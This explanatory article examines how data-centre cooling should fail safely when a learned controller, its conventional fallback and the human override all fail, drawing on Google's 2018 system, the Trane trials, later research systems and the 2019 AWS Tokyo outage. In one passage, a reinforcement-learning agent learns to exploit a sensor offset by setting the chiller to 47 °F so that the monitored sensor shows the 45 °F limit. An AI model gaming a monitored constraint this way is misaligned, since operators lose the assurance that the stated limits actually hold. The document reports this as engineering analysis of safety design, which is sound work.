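# Safe states for data centres when the learned controller, its fallback and the human override all fail

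## What a safe state is, and what happens without one

A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Almost all the electricity the computers draw turns into heat, so the cooling has to run for as long as they do. In some data centres, a learned controller, which is software trained on data, now chooses cooling settings such as fan speed or water temperature. The engineers who install one usually assume that if it fails, a conventional controller or a person can take over. A safe state is a condition of the equipment, chosen in advance for when neither can, that keeps a given harm within a stated limit for a stated time.

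### From chip to cooling tower

In an air-cooled hall, fans inside the servers pull cool air across the chips and blow it out warm. The warm air passes through an air handler, a large cabinet with fans and a coil of cold water that absorbs the heat. Pumps circulate this chilled water in a closed loop through a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second stream, the condenser water. The condenser water carries the heat to an outdoor cooling tower. In the simulation benchmark *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), the tower sprays the water over a filling material while fans draw air through, and the heat leaves with the air.

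Denser computers need liquid closer to the chip. The most common arrangement is a cold plate, a metal block on the chip with coolant running through it. The coolant carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit, whose heat exchanger serves the same function for liquid-cooled racks as the air handler does for air-cooled ones, according to *Estimating data center water use* (2026). Cold plates usually remove 70% to 80% of a server's heat, according to Davis and Bizo (2023) in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, a report from the data-centre advisory body Uptime Institute. Air has to remove the rest. A liquid-cooled hall therefore tends to have two cooling systems that can fail, and both often depend on the same chilled water.

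Some cooling plants remove heat without a chiller. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) covers plants ranging from conventional chilled-water designs to warm-water designs, which can release their heat to the outside air without refrigeration. In a 2025 call for research, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, the engineering society ASHRAE listed five routes by which heat from liquid-cooled chips leaves a building. A safe state that works for one route may rely on equipment that another does not have.

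Each step has its own controls. Conventional feedback controllers hold a temperature or humidity at a target value, called a setpoint, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, typically operates the machine. Learned controllers mostly adjust the setpoints. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates part of a Malaysian data centre in which an optimiser chooses new values every five minutes for the air handlers' supply temperature and fan speeds and for the chilled water temperature. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) models liquid cooling for the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its agents set the coolant temperature and pump flow at each distribution unit, the opening of the valve that feeds each group of servers, and the temperature of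 the water returning from the cooling towers.

### The chain of protection

The learned controller sits on top of older controls, so the system can fall back on them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments by Luo and colleagues on the cooling of two commercial buildings. Their agent recommended setpoints for the existing controllers to track, and it returned control to the building's ordinary rule-based sequence whenever it had no safe action. This handover depends on the agent working well enough to detect the problem. In case the agent crashes, designers can add a watchdog, a timer that triggers a set response when an expected signal stops arriving.

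The full chain, in the order in which a designer would normally rely on it, looks like this:

1. The learned controller chooses the settings.
2. The revert path, automatic or operated by a person, takes control away from it.
3. The fallback controller, conventional and rule-based, runs the plant instead.
4. The human override lets an operator command the equipment directly, against or without the controllers.
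5. The safe state is where the equipment goes, or stays, when none of these is available.

A single fault can disable the first four items in the list, so that what happens next depends on the fifth, the equipment itself. The learned controller, the fallback controller and the operator's screen may all send their commands through the same PLC, over the same network. Engineers call a fault that disables several supposedly separate protections a common-cause failure. In Tokyo in 2019, according to The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades*, the PLCs for some air handlers stopped responding after the main cooling control system had already failed. That control system was conventional, as was the automation in most of the documented outages, but these outages are relevant to learned controllers because a learned controller acts through the same PLCs, motors and valves.

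The human override can also work perfectly and still come too late. Whether it comes in time depends on the time budget, which is the time between loss of control and the first unacceptable harm. ASHRAE gives air-cooled servers a time constant of 5 to 10 minutes, which is roughly how long a temperature takes to cover two-thirds of the way to its new level. For liquid-cooled servers that lose their coolant flow at full processor load, ASHRAE cites measurements of around 30 seconds before the chips throttle, or slow themselves down to shed heat. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap between them is so wide that this doesn't matter much. The 30-second measurements come from servers rated at no more than 160 watts, and ASHRAE wants new tests at up to 1,000 watts per chip. Nobody can walk to a pump room in 30 seconds, so in a hall with that time budget, an override that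 depends on a person reaching the equipment should probably not count as protection against loss of flow.

### Safe states and undefined behaviour

A definition of a safe state is useful only if it specifies a condition of the equipment, a limit on some harm, and a duration. "Every air handler runs at full fan speed with its water valve fully open, and no server takes in air above 27 °C, for at least thirty minutes" has all three and can be tested by an engineer, whereas "the cooling fails safe" has none. The 27 °C limit comes from the Malaysian data centre's service agreement; the thirty minutes is only an example. Safety standards use more formal wording.

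Without a defined safe state, equipment can end up in a condition for which nobody has specified or tested its response. Suppose a valve meters chilled water into an air handler's coil, and the signal that tells it how far to open disappears. An engineer writing for Control Global, a trade publication on industrial control, gives four possible responses to a loss of air or electrical power. The valve can close fully (fail-closed), open fully (fail-open), stay in its last position (fail-in-place) or go on regulating. In the first two cases, a spring moves the valve, and its arrangement determines the direction. Without a spring or a battery, a standard electric actuator stays wherever it was when the power failed, according to *Control Valve Fail-Safe Modes Explained*, a guide from the valve maker Forbes Marshall. Fail-open is the natural choice for chilled water, at least when overheating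 is the worry.

The label "fail-open" doesn't specify which failure opens the valve. A positioner converts a control signal into air pressure on the valve's actuator. When the double-acting version of one Siemens positioner loses its signal, it drives the actuator to one end of its travel. When it loses its air supply, it traps the pressure and the valve holds still. A valve marked "fail-open" on a drawing could open if its signal cable is cut but stay where it is if its air line bursts.

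The fail-open label does not cover every failure. *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a chemical plant where the linkage between the actuator and positioner of a fail-open chilled-water valve broke. The valve stayed closed while the control screen showed it fully open. The reactor heated up, and over seven minutes the operator could not find the fault and did not open the emergency bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit, which released material to the environment but injured nobody. The plant still had a designed state to fall back on after the valve failed, its display misled the operator and the human override went unused.

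Control software raises the same difficulty. BACnet, a common protocol for building controls, gives each output sixteen priority slots. According to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*, the output takes the value in the highest-priority filled slot, and a stored default applies only if all sixteen are empty. So if a controller freezes without clearing its slot, its last command stands and the default doesn't apply. In its instructions for one family of building controllers, Siemens requires installers to configure an equipment-safe default for every output. The controller uses that default when it restarts after a power loss, unless a manual command was in place before the loss. The manual command survives the restart and outranks the default, so a valve setting that a technician made by hand and forgot would in effect replace the safe state.

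Undefined behaviour is often harmless, but one harmless failure gives no assurance about the next, because nobody has chosen the state the equipment ends up in or checked it against the worst load. If the valve on an air handler freezes half open on a cold night, with half the servers idle, the temperature barely moves, and the operators may well conclude that the hall can cope with a dead controller. If the valve then freezes in the same position on a hot afternoon with every server busy, the hall overheats. The first failure was evidence only about that valve position at that load and in that weather.

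Holding the last position can still be a safe state if someone has shown that every position the valve might hold gives enough cooling for the stated time. That is harder to show under a learned controller, because an optimiser saves energy by reducing flow and fan speed towards the minimum that keeps temperatures within limits. The position it leaves behind is therefore likely to give less spare cooling than one left by a cautious fixed rule.

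### States that need power and states that need none

A train's brakes apply when the pressure in the brake pipe drops, so a broken pipe or a failed compressor stops the train. A train standing on level track is safe without further action. Designers of dangerous machinery like this arrangement because the most common failure, loss of energy, leads to the safe state by itself.

A data hall behaves the other way round, because full cooling is an energised state that needs continuous electricity, turning motors and moving water. Engineered Systems' *The heat is on but the CRACs are off* recounts how the chillers, pumps and air units stop when the power fails, air and water coast for a few seconds, and the temperature starts to climb. The computers keep running because most data centres back them up with an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), batteries that carry the load until generators take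 over. Most don't do the same for the cooling, which Davis and Bizo attribute to cost. The cooling restarts only once the generators are running, which can take up to a minute. Reaching full capacity takes longer. In the magazine's example of a restart, eight and a half minutes pass before properly chilled water reaches the air units again.

During that interval the hall has full heat and little or no cooling, which no designer would choose as a safe state. Air-cooled halls have generally come through it without harm because the air and the building warm slowly. Davis and Bizo estimate that a tank that immerses servers in fluid can often ride through a loss of cooling for tens of minutes, while cold plates working near their capacity may have only a few seconds. Designers can extend this time by adding water. According to an engineering column for ASME, the American mechanical engineers'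 society, piping with enough volume or a small storage tank absorbs heat while the central plant responds. A pump generally still has to keep the water moving, so it needs battery power too.

The de-energised state available to a data hall is power off, for the computers as well as the cooling. Once the computers stop, they stop making heat, and the hall can stay that way indefinitely even if every controller has failed. With a healthy UPS, the computers stay on until something switches them off, a step the train does not need. A person at a breaker, a command from management software, or the protective shutdown built into the chips and servers can do this, but at least one of them has to work.

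### Four things to protect

Power off is the most dependable safe state for a data hall, but customers would regard it as an outage. ASHRAE's 2024 bulletin on liquid cooling, as reported in Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, separates two of the possible harms, which are lost computing performance and hardware damage from a rapid rise in temperature. Two others are overloading of the electrical supply and loss of unfinished work. The usual last protections guard against some of these harms better than others.

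| Protection | What it mainly protects | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum cooling | Equipment and service | Power, motors and water throughout | Extra electricity |
| Power cap, an enforced upper limit on the draw of a chip, server or row | The electrical supply; it also cuts heat | A working limiter at the computers | Slower computing |
| Checkpoint, a saved copy of a computation from which it can resume | Work | Storage, and time to write before the stop | Some computing time |
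| Shutdown | Equipment | A working switch, then nothing | Service, and any unsaved work |

These protections can interfere with each other. A fan's power draw rises with the cube of its speed, a relation that Wang and colleagues build into their model, so taking fans from 80% to full speed nearly doubles their consumption. On grid power this raises the electricity bill, but on generators with little spare capacity, maximum cooling could overload the supply that the cooling depends on, unless load shedding (slowing or switching off computers) frees enough capacity first. A checkpoint doesn't protect the hardware, and it is useful only if it finishes before the shutdown. Moving work to another site must also finish before the shutdown. In its bulletin, ASHRAE asks operators to fit the move within the shortest time before the servers throttle.

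More cooling is the wrong response to some hazards. When a hose leaks in a liquid-cooled rack, operators may have to stop the work, isolate the affected servers and operate both power circuits and cooling valves, according to NVIDIA's (2026) description of software that coordinates these steps. If the water is already inside a server's casing, the time before it affects the computers is "effectively zero", according to Davis and Bizo. A valve that springs open when it loses its signal is right for a hot room, but here it would keep feeding the leak.

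## Google's learned cooling controller and later systems

Google published the best-known account of a learned cooling controller in a company blog post in August 2018. The post describes the system as it was then, but it is still useful because it lists the safety mechanisms individually, so a reader can consider whether each would survive a failure of the plant's ordinary controls.

### The 2018 system

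Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind started in 2016 with software that only gave advice. It recommended cooling settings, and the operators vetted them and applied them by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the software could get similar savings without them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that followed, which controlled the cooling directly in several Google data centres under the operators' supervision. It went through the same steps every five minutes:

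1. Software in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The agent dropped any combination that broke its safety constraints or in which it had little confidence, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use from the rest.
4. The cloud sent the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

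At launch, the plant used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before, and about 30% less after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Both energy savings are relative to the plant's own earlier performance, which is weaker evidence than a trial against a conventional controller over the same period.

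According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% cut in cooling energy reported for Google's 2016 software because the result was not peer reviewed or reproducible. Their own controller cut cooling costs at Google's data centres by 17.9%. It used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the plant.

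Google restricted the 2018 agent to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The narrow range also helps if the agent, its fallback and the human override all fail, because the last settings the agent applied will probably be cautious ones. That protection shrinks as the range widens.

### Eight mechanisms and what each one needs

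Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't say what each depends on, so the right-hand column below is inferred from what each mechanism does.

| Mechanism | What must still work for it to act |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the agent drops actions in which it has low confidence | The agent itself, and sensor data that resembles its training data |
| Two-layer verification: the cloud checks each action, then the site checks it again | The cloud software for one check, the local control system for the other |
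| Constant communication between the cloud and the plant | The network link, and something on site that notices when it drops |
| Continuous monitoring for broken safety constraints | The sensors, and whichever computer runs the monitor |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a broken constraint | The monitor that triggers it, and on-site controls that can put the equipment into that state |
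| Smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes | The on-site controls that move the plant from the old settings to the new ones |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | The local control system, its sensors and its connections to the equipment |
| Human override, which outranks the agent | A person who has noticed the problem, and a working path from that person's screen or switch to the equipment |

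This design copes well with a crash of the cloud software, because the local control system still works and can take over with its own rules and accept commands from the operators. Engineers use the term run-time assurance for designs in which a simpler, trusted controller is ready to replace a complex one.

The protection is much weaker if the local control system fails, as conventional controls did in Tokyo in 2019. Neither the on-site check nor the backup rules can run, and no controller is left to move the equipment into the neutral state. Human override still works only if the operators can reach the motors and valves by a route that avoids the failed system, such as a hand switch on each machine. Gamble and Gao write that override is "always available and will supersede any AI actions". The most natural reading is that the agent cannot overrule a person, which does not guarantee that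 the person's command will reach the pump.

The neutral state is the closest item on the list to a safe state, but Gamble and Gao give no equipment condition, limit or duration for it. It could be a fixed set of cautious setpoints or simply a return to the ordinary rules. Either way, it appears to rely on working on-site controls, as do the backup rules and probably the override, and the public description doesn't cover what happens without them. Google may well have chosen fail positions for its valves and default speeds for its fans, but a blog post for general readers is an unlikely place to describe them.

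### The Google and Trane trials

A later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives much of the detail that the blog post lacks. It describes the commercial-building experiments mentioned earlier, which Google and DeepMind ran at two sites with Trane, a building-management company. One site was a chiller plant serving several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres.

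That algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward, in this case for using the least energy. The label hardly matters for the design of a safe state, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

Every five minutes, the agent generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, each a set of 12 choices such as chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. It discarded any candidate that broke one of 59 limits on the settings themselves, which it could enforce with certainty because it chose the settings. It also had to predict later sensor readings, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and discarded candidates that risked breaking one of 24 limits on those readings.

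Ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, made each prediction. The agent kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread (the standard deviation), u is the limit, and α sets how cautious the agent is. In the trials α was 1. Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45 °F and the networks predict 44.5 °F on average. With a spread of 0.3 the sum is 44.8 and the action stays. With a spread of 0.8 the sum is 45.3, and the agent throws the action out even though the average prediction is the same. The less the networks agree, the more margin an action needs.

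The agent usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it tried a promising action whose outcome was less certain, in order to learn. Luo and colleagues say that the filter keeps sensor readings within their limits only if the model's predictions are right. Ten networks trained on the same data can also make similar predictions that are all wrong, most likely about conditions missing from the data, which probably include a plant with a failed controller.

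The existing rule-based program automatically resumed control if the agent had no action left to choose or broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Staff at either company could also switch the agent off if they disliked its recommendations, and it then stayed off until Trane switched it back on. The rule-based program was the default throughout, so someone had to deliberately give the agent control.

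The trials tested this revert path in service, but always with a working building-management system ready to take over. In some rounds the agent produced no actions because the constraints contradicted one another. The building managers had never before had to write their limits down so exactly. Bad data also caused trouble. The software filled short gaps with recent readings, but engineers found some sensor faults only when they watched the agent closely or noticed that it was no longer controlling the plant.

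The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's rules at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept sensor readings within their limits about as often as the rules did. Each trial lasted three months. The agent and the rules ran on alternate days, and Luo and colleagues compared only hours with similar weather and load, which makes this a much better test than a comparison with past performance. They also excluded the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's lingering effects would not distort the other's results. But a fallback controller in a data hall has to handle the plant from the first minute, in whatever state the agent left it.

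The agent's last setting may be a poor one to hold if the agent fails. For example, a temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, to which the 45 °F limit applied. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F at the main sensor and saved energy. If the agent had failed with that setpoint in place and a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the water would have come out at 47 °F, over the limit, even though every device was following its settings.

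### Systems from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence from a working data centre comes from China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent offline, using 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms that hosted a large video-sharing site, with no experiments on the plant. In 2024 the agent ran for more than 2,000 hours, controlling four, then six, then all of the ten or eleven air handlers in a room. The air handlers used 14% to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under their usual feedback controllers, and cold-aisle temperatures stayed within the 25 °C limit.

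This design handled safety through a penalty that cut the agent's reward during training as temperatures rose past the limit, so the agent learned to avoid exceeding it. Zhan and colleagues concede that a penalty may not ensure safety under some special conditions, and they describe no fallback.

The omission matters more because Zhan and colleagues' agent runs on a server in the building and writes fan speeds and valve openings straight to the air handlers. At the Trane sites the agent mostly chose setpoints, so if it had failed, the controllers below it could have kept regulating to the last one. If Zhan and colleagues' server stopped and the air handlers kept the last values they had received, nothing would respond to a rise in temperature. The air handlers might instead return to their own controllers after a timeout, but Zhan and colleagues don't say which would happen.

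In much of the testing, air handlers outside the agent's control provided some protection in case it failed. In the longest run, which lasted 14 days, the agent controlled four of the room's ten air handlers and conventional controllers ran the other six. In the main comparison, the runs in which the agent controlled every air handler lasted 24 hours in one room and about 55 hours in the other.

DCVerse, a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, has more elaborate protection but a weaker test. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents propose actions, and a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data, tries out each one before any reaches the plant. The software moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe one and then selects the best. An engineer can approve the choice, change it or fall back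 on a conservative strategy.

That conservative strategy comes from the same library of policies as the others, so it needs the DCVerse software, the sensors and the network. It guards against a bad decision but would not help if the platform went down. The test also took place in simulation, on a twin whose average errors on the main power and temperature measures were below 3% of the real plant's values. The best agent saved 4.09% against conventional rules and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout. But the same twin was used to vet and score the agents, so a mistake in it could have gone unnoticed.

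A trained agent also goes out of date when operators add servers or change the temperature limits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *DCoPilot*, where a language model writes the training objective and a neural network then generates a new controller for each new specification without retraining. They simulated 40 days of an air-cooled site with two such changes. DCoPilot's average excursion outside the temperature limits stayed below 0.1 °C, while a rival method that spent ten days retraining after each change reached 4 °C. Li and colleagues say their constraints are soft, with no worst-case guarantee, and leave run-time safety layers to future work.

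With their rival method, the old agent kept sending commands on time during the ten days of retraining, but it based them on how the data hall had been before it changed. A watchdog that triggers only when commands stop would never have triggered.

The results for liquid cooling come from simulation and from records. In Naug and colleagues' model of the Frontier supercomputer, the best agents kept groups of servers between 20 and 40 °C for 96% of the time, against 77% for a controller based on ASHRAE's standard rules, and cut average cooling-tower power by 13%. When agents set the coolant's temperature and flow but not the valves, they kept the servers in that range only 65% of the time, less than the rule-based controller did. Naug and colleagues use the rule-based controller as a benchmark and don't present it as a fallback.

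*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses Frontier's operating data to estimate how much energy better settings would have saved. Changes restricted only by physical limits would have saved about 82 of the 85 megawatt-hours of excess cooling energy per year. After further filters, including one that kept only changes resembling past operation, the estimate fell to about 13. The study did not control the plant, so it needed no fallback, but it suggests how much of the saving a cautious operator might have to give up.

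### What is deployed now

Some data centres use learned controllers, but how many do so today is poorly documented. Google's post shows that several of its sites used one in 2018, but not what they run now. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviews 28 studies of control. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production site. These counts are rough because the reviewers classified the studies from their abstracts. They also leave out any controllers that companies run without publishing papers about them.

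Zhan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most data centres still used conventional, semi-automatic control, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres was at an early stage. Zhang and colleagues also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, largely because operators had become more aware that AI could add new points of failure.

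The reported savings don't help an operator choose between these systems, because the studies use different baselines and count different equipment. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which savings from machine learning range from 2% to 89%. The stated fallbacks are easier to compare. Each is another controller or a more cautious policy, and each needs working sensors, a working network and equipment that still responds to commands.

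## Tokyo 2019: maximum cooling and the manual bypass both fail

On 23 August 2019, part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in Tokyo overheated even though its designers had planned for a failure of the cooling controls. They had chosen maximum cooling as the safe state and given operators a way to bypass the control system. Neither worked in the affected area, because both depended on the same PLCs. The automation was conventional, and Amazon mentions no learned controller in its account, but the system that crashed resembles the one a learned controller would normally fall back on.

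### From a routine handover to hot servers

According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon EBS Service Event* (2019), the control system ran on several host computers so that it could survive the loss of one. It communicated with some fans, chillers and sensors directly and with others through PLCs. Just before the outage, it was moving from one host to another. During such a handover, the control system exchanges data with other control systems and the cooling equipment so that the new host has current information about the plant. A bug in third-party code caused too much of this data exchange, and the control system stopped responding.

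The trouble started in a mechanism meant to keep the plant under control. Switching from a learned controller to its fallback carries a similar risk, because the fallback also has to find out what state the plant is in. This happens rarely, so a bug in that step could go unnoticed for years.

Amazon designs its data centres so that the cooling goes to maximum if the control system fails and stays there until the system recovers. The cooling did go to maximum in most of the building, but in a small part it shut down. The operators then tried "purge" mode, which bypasses the control system and quickly blows the hot air out, but that failed too. The temperature rose until servers began to power off.

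With the control system down, the operators could see very little of what the cooling equipment was doing. They had to inspect and reset every affected machine by hand and put it into maximum cooling. While doing this, they found that the PLCs controlling some of the air handlers had also stopped responding. After they reset the PLCs, the area began to cool.

Most of the times below come from Amazon. The two status notices come from TechWave (2019), a Japanese technology site that copied them from the AWS status page that afternoon.

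| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 12:36 | The control system stops responding, part of the cooling shuts down, and purge fails |
| 12:36 | The first servers shut down from overheating |
| 13:18 | AWS posts its first notice, about connection problems |
| 13:21 | Some requests to start new virtual servers begin to fail |
| 14:27 | AWS reports that it has identified the root cause |
| 15:21 | The cooling is running again and temperatures start to fall |
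| 16:05 | Customers can again start virtual servers in the affected zone |
| 18:30 | The vast majority of the affected servers and storage volumes have recovered |

AWS gives no clock times for the events before 12:36, so an outsider can't work out the hall's time budget. It places the purge attempt before the servers began to power off, which suggests that the operators noticed the problem early enough. But they had no working way to control the equipment, and restoring one took 2 hours and 45 minutes from the first server shutdown, including 54 minutes after AWS had announced that it knew the cause.

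The outage hit a small percentage of the servers in one availability zone, a group of data centres that AWS isolates from the others in the region. Some hardware failed, and Amazon had to retire some of the virtual servers and storage volumes on it. In a status message that day, reproduced by the search-software company Elastic in *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1* (2019), Amazon blamed this damage on the loss of power. In its later summary, it also blamed excessive heat. Tech Monitor reported that AWS had cut the power to the affected areas, but Amazon said the servers powered off when they became too hot. That automatic shutdown was the last protection left, and it appears to have prevented most of the damage.

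Moving work to other machines was also harder than usual. At 14:04 Elastic reported that faults in AWS's interfaces were making it harder to create replacement capacity. Amazon later found that a few customers had seen unexpected errors even though they had spread an application over several zones, as it recommends.

### One controller in both paths

In the affected area, maximum cooling and purge both depended on the air handler's PLC, even though equipment starts the first automatically and a person starts the second. A working PLC that loses contact with the control system can apply a stored default, such as full fan speed, but one that has locked up can neither apply the default nor pass on an operator's purge command. Amazon states that the PLC failures stopped both modes from working, but it was still investigating how the bug had affected the PLCs when it published its summary. The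 bug most likely affected them through the flood of messages.

Heavy network traffic had already disabled controllers at Browns Ferry, an American nuclear power plant. Two pumps that circulate water through a reactor stopped because the controllers for their variable-speed drives no longer responded. In a notice to plant operators quoted by OODA Loop, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added that a PLC in the water-treatment system had failed at the same moment, although it was dual redundant. In a letter, the NRC (2007) confirmed that excessive traffic on the internal control network caused the drive controllers to fail.

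Every device on such a network has to spend time reading each broadcast message, even one meant for another device, so a flood of them can slow a controller down or lock it up, according to the notice, which Dale Peterson quotes. Duplicating a controller is little help if both copies are on the same network. The operators at Browns Ferry shut the reactor down by hand. Before restarting it, the plant disconnected the drive controllers from the network, and it later installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching them, according to the NRC.

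Unplugging the control system and checking that the air handlers speed up would test Tokyo's default only for a control system that goes silent. The air handlers would probably pass, since they did speed up in most of the building during the incident. But the control system most likely overwhelmed the PLCs before it stopped responding. A PLC that has locked up responds differently from one that has only lost contact with the control system, and in Tokyo the locked-up PLCs left the cooling off.

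### Why a bypass is better than another controller

Amazon disabled the type of handover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognise the problem and reset the equipment. It also began modifying the air handlers so that purge mode bypasses the PLCs completely, an approach it had already started using in its newest designs.

Disabling the handover removes one trigger but leaves the PLCs vulnerable to any others. Amazon was confident that its training would now let staff reset the equipment before customers noticed anything. To do that, staff would have to find and reset the PLCs before the hall overheats. The training is harder to judge because Amazon didn't publish how long the reset or the overheating takes.

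The bypass is the strongest of the changes because it removes the dependence on a shared part, the PLC. The same flood of messages would also lock up a second PLC of the same type running the same code on the same network. A direct circuit from a switch to a fan motor has no software to crash and no messages to process. Amazon doesn't describe its new wiring, but any bypass that avoids the PLCs completely would have this advantage.

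Reliability engineers give credit for this kind of difference. O'Reilly's *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, part of a reliability handbook, contains a checklist for estimating how often redundant channels will fail together. More points mean a lower estimate. In one of its two scoring columns, an electronic channel paired with a mechanical or pneumatic one can earn 100 points, and one paired with relays can earn 90. The checklist also gives up to 95 points for putting programmable channels in separate rooms or buildings. Separation protects against fire or a leak, but it would not have protected against a message flood, which reaches every room on the network. Channels can therefore score well overall and still share a part whose failure disables them all.

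Even with the bypass, purge needs electricity, working fans and an operator who has noticed the problem. The air that replaces the hot exhaust presumably comes from outdoors, and in Tokyo in August that air is warm and humid.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a learned controller fails and three layers of protection remain: the fallback controller, automatic maximum cooling and purge. Each fails on one in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when somebody or something needs it to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

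0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. To allow for shared faults, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) describe in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β that has a shared cause and a fraction 1 − β that is independent. If p is the chance that a layer fails on demand, the chance that all three fail is approximately

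βp + [(1 − β)p]³

The left-hand term is the chance of a shared failure, which takes out every layer at once. The right-hand term is the chance that all three fail separately. With β at 5% and p at 0.01, this gives

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0095³ = 0.0005 + 0.00000086 ≈ 0.0005

or about 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the independent figure. Almost all of the result comes from the shared term, so adding a fourth layer with the same shared cause would leave it practically unchanged. Halving β would halve it.

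The calculation assumes that all three layers are equally reliable, that a shared failure always disables all of them, and that their other failures are independent. It also assumes that the event that calls on the layers does not damage them. That last assumption failed in Tokyo, where the bug that disabled the control system apparently locked up the PLCs as well. If one control-system failure in 50 also locked the PLCs, maximum cooling and purge would fail together in at least 2% of control-system failures, however reliable each had been in separate tests.

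The 5% is uncertain. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the safety standard IEC 61508 lists values up to 5% for programmable electronics and up to 10% for field equipment. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, the highest being for fire dampers, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. In the formula above, their values give about 11 to 20 failures in 10,000. The rates varied greatly between installations, so a data centre shouldn't simply adopt these values, but they are a reason to distrust a low β that no records support.

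Heat may raise β further. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model for American nuclear plants. Its starting estimates for shared failures are two to three times the general ones when the cause is environmental, a category that includes abnormal temperature. An overheating hall could well stress any controllers inside it.

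Ma and colleagues also note that the β model was built for redundant components that happen to fail from the same cause, which limits its use for a case like Tokyo. When a single digital controller can disable several systems, they recommend modelling the dependency explicitly.

That is easy to do here. Suppose that maximum cooling and purge each still fail on one demand in 100, and that a locked PLC accounts for half of those failures. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The PLC is then locked on 5 demands in 1,000, and each protection has other faults of its own about as often. The chance that both fail is

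0.005 + 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005

Treating the two as independent would give 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is 50 times too low. Adding a second PLC that locks up under the same flood leaves the chance of losing both at 0.005. If purge bypasses the PLC, its chance of failure drops to 0.005, and the chance of losing both becomes 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.00005. This is 100 times lower than with the shared PLC, provided the bypass shares nothing else with the automatic default.

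### When maximum cooling does harm

Amazon's operators wanted maximum cooling and couldn't get it, but in some conditions maximum cooling damages equipment. Facebook encountered one such condition in 2011 at its data centre in Prineville, Oregon, which has no chillers. Dampers let in outside air, a fine mist cools or humidifies it, and a wall of fans pushes it into the hall. The controls were conventional there too.

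In late June, as the weather changed quickly, a faulty control sequence completely closed the outside-air dampers, according to the Open Compute Project's *Learning Lessons at the Prineville Data Center* (2011). The hall recirculated hot, dry exhaust, and the misting system responded by spraying at 100%. Air reached the servers at more than 80 °F (27 °C) and more than 95% relative humidity, and water condensed on the concrete floor. Many servers rebooted, and a few shut down because their power supplies had failed.

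To find out why, engineers put a server in a test chamber at 97% relative humidity and raised the temperature from 15 to 30 °C over ten minutes. After about six minutes, water started to form on a capacitor in the power supply, and it kept forming for another nine. The metal case was dripping, but the power supply's circuit board stayed warm enough to remain dry. The engineers concluded that droplets had very probably blown onto the boards from wet cables and connectors when maintenance staff increased the airflow to deal with the problem. If so, the failures came partly from a human override that most people would assume is safe.

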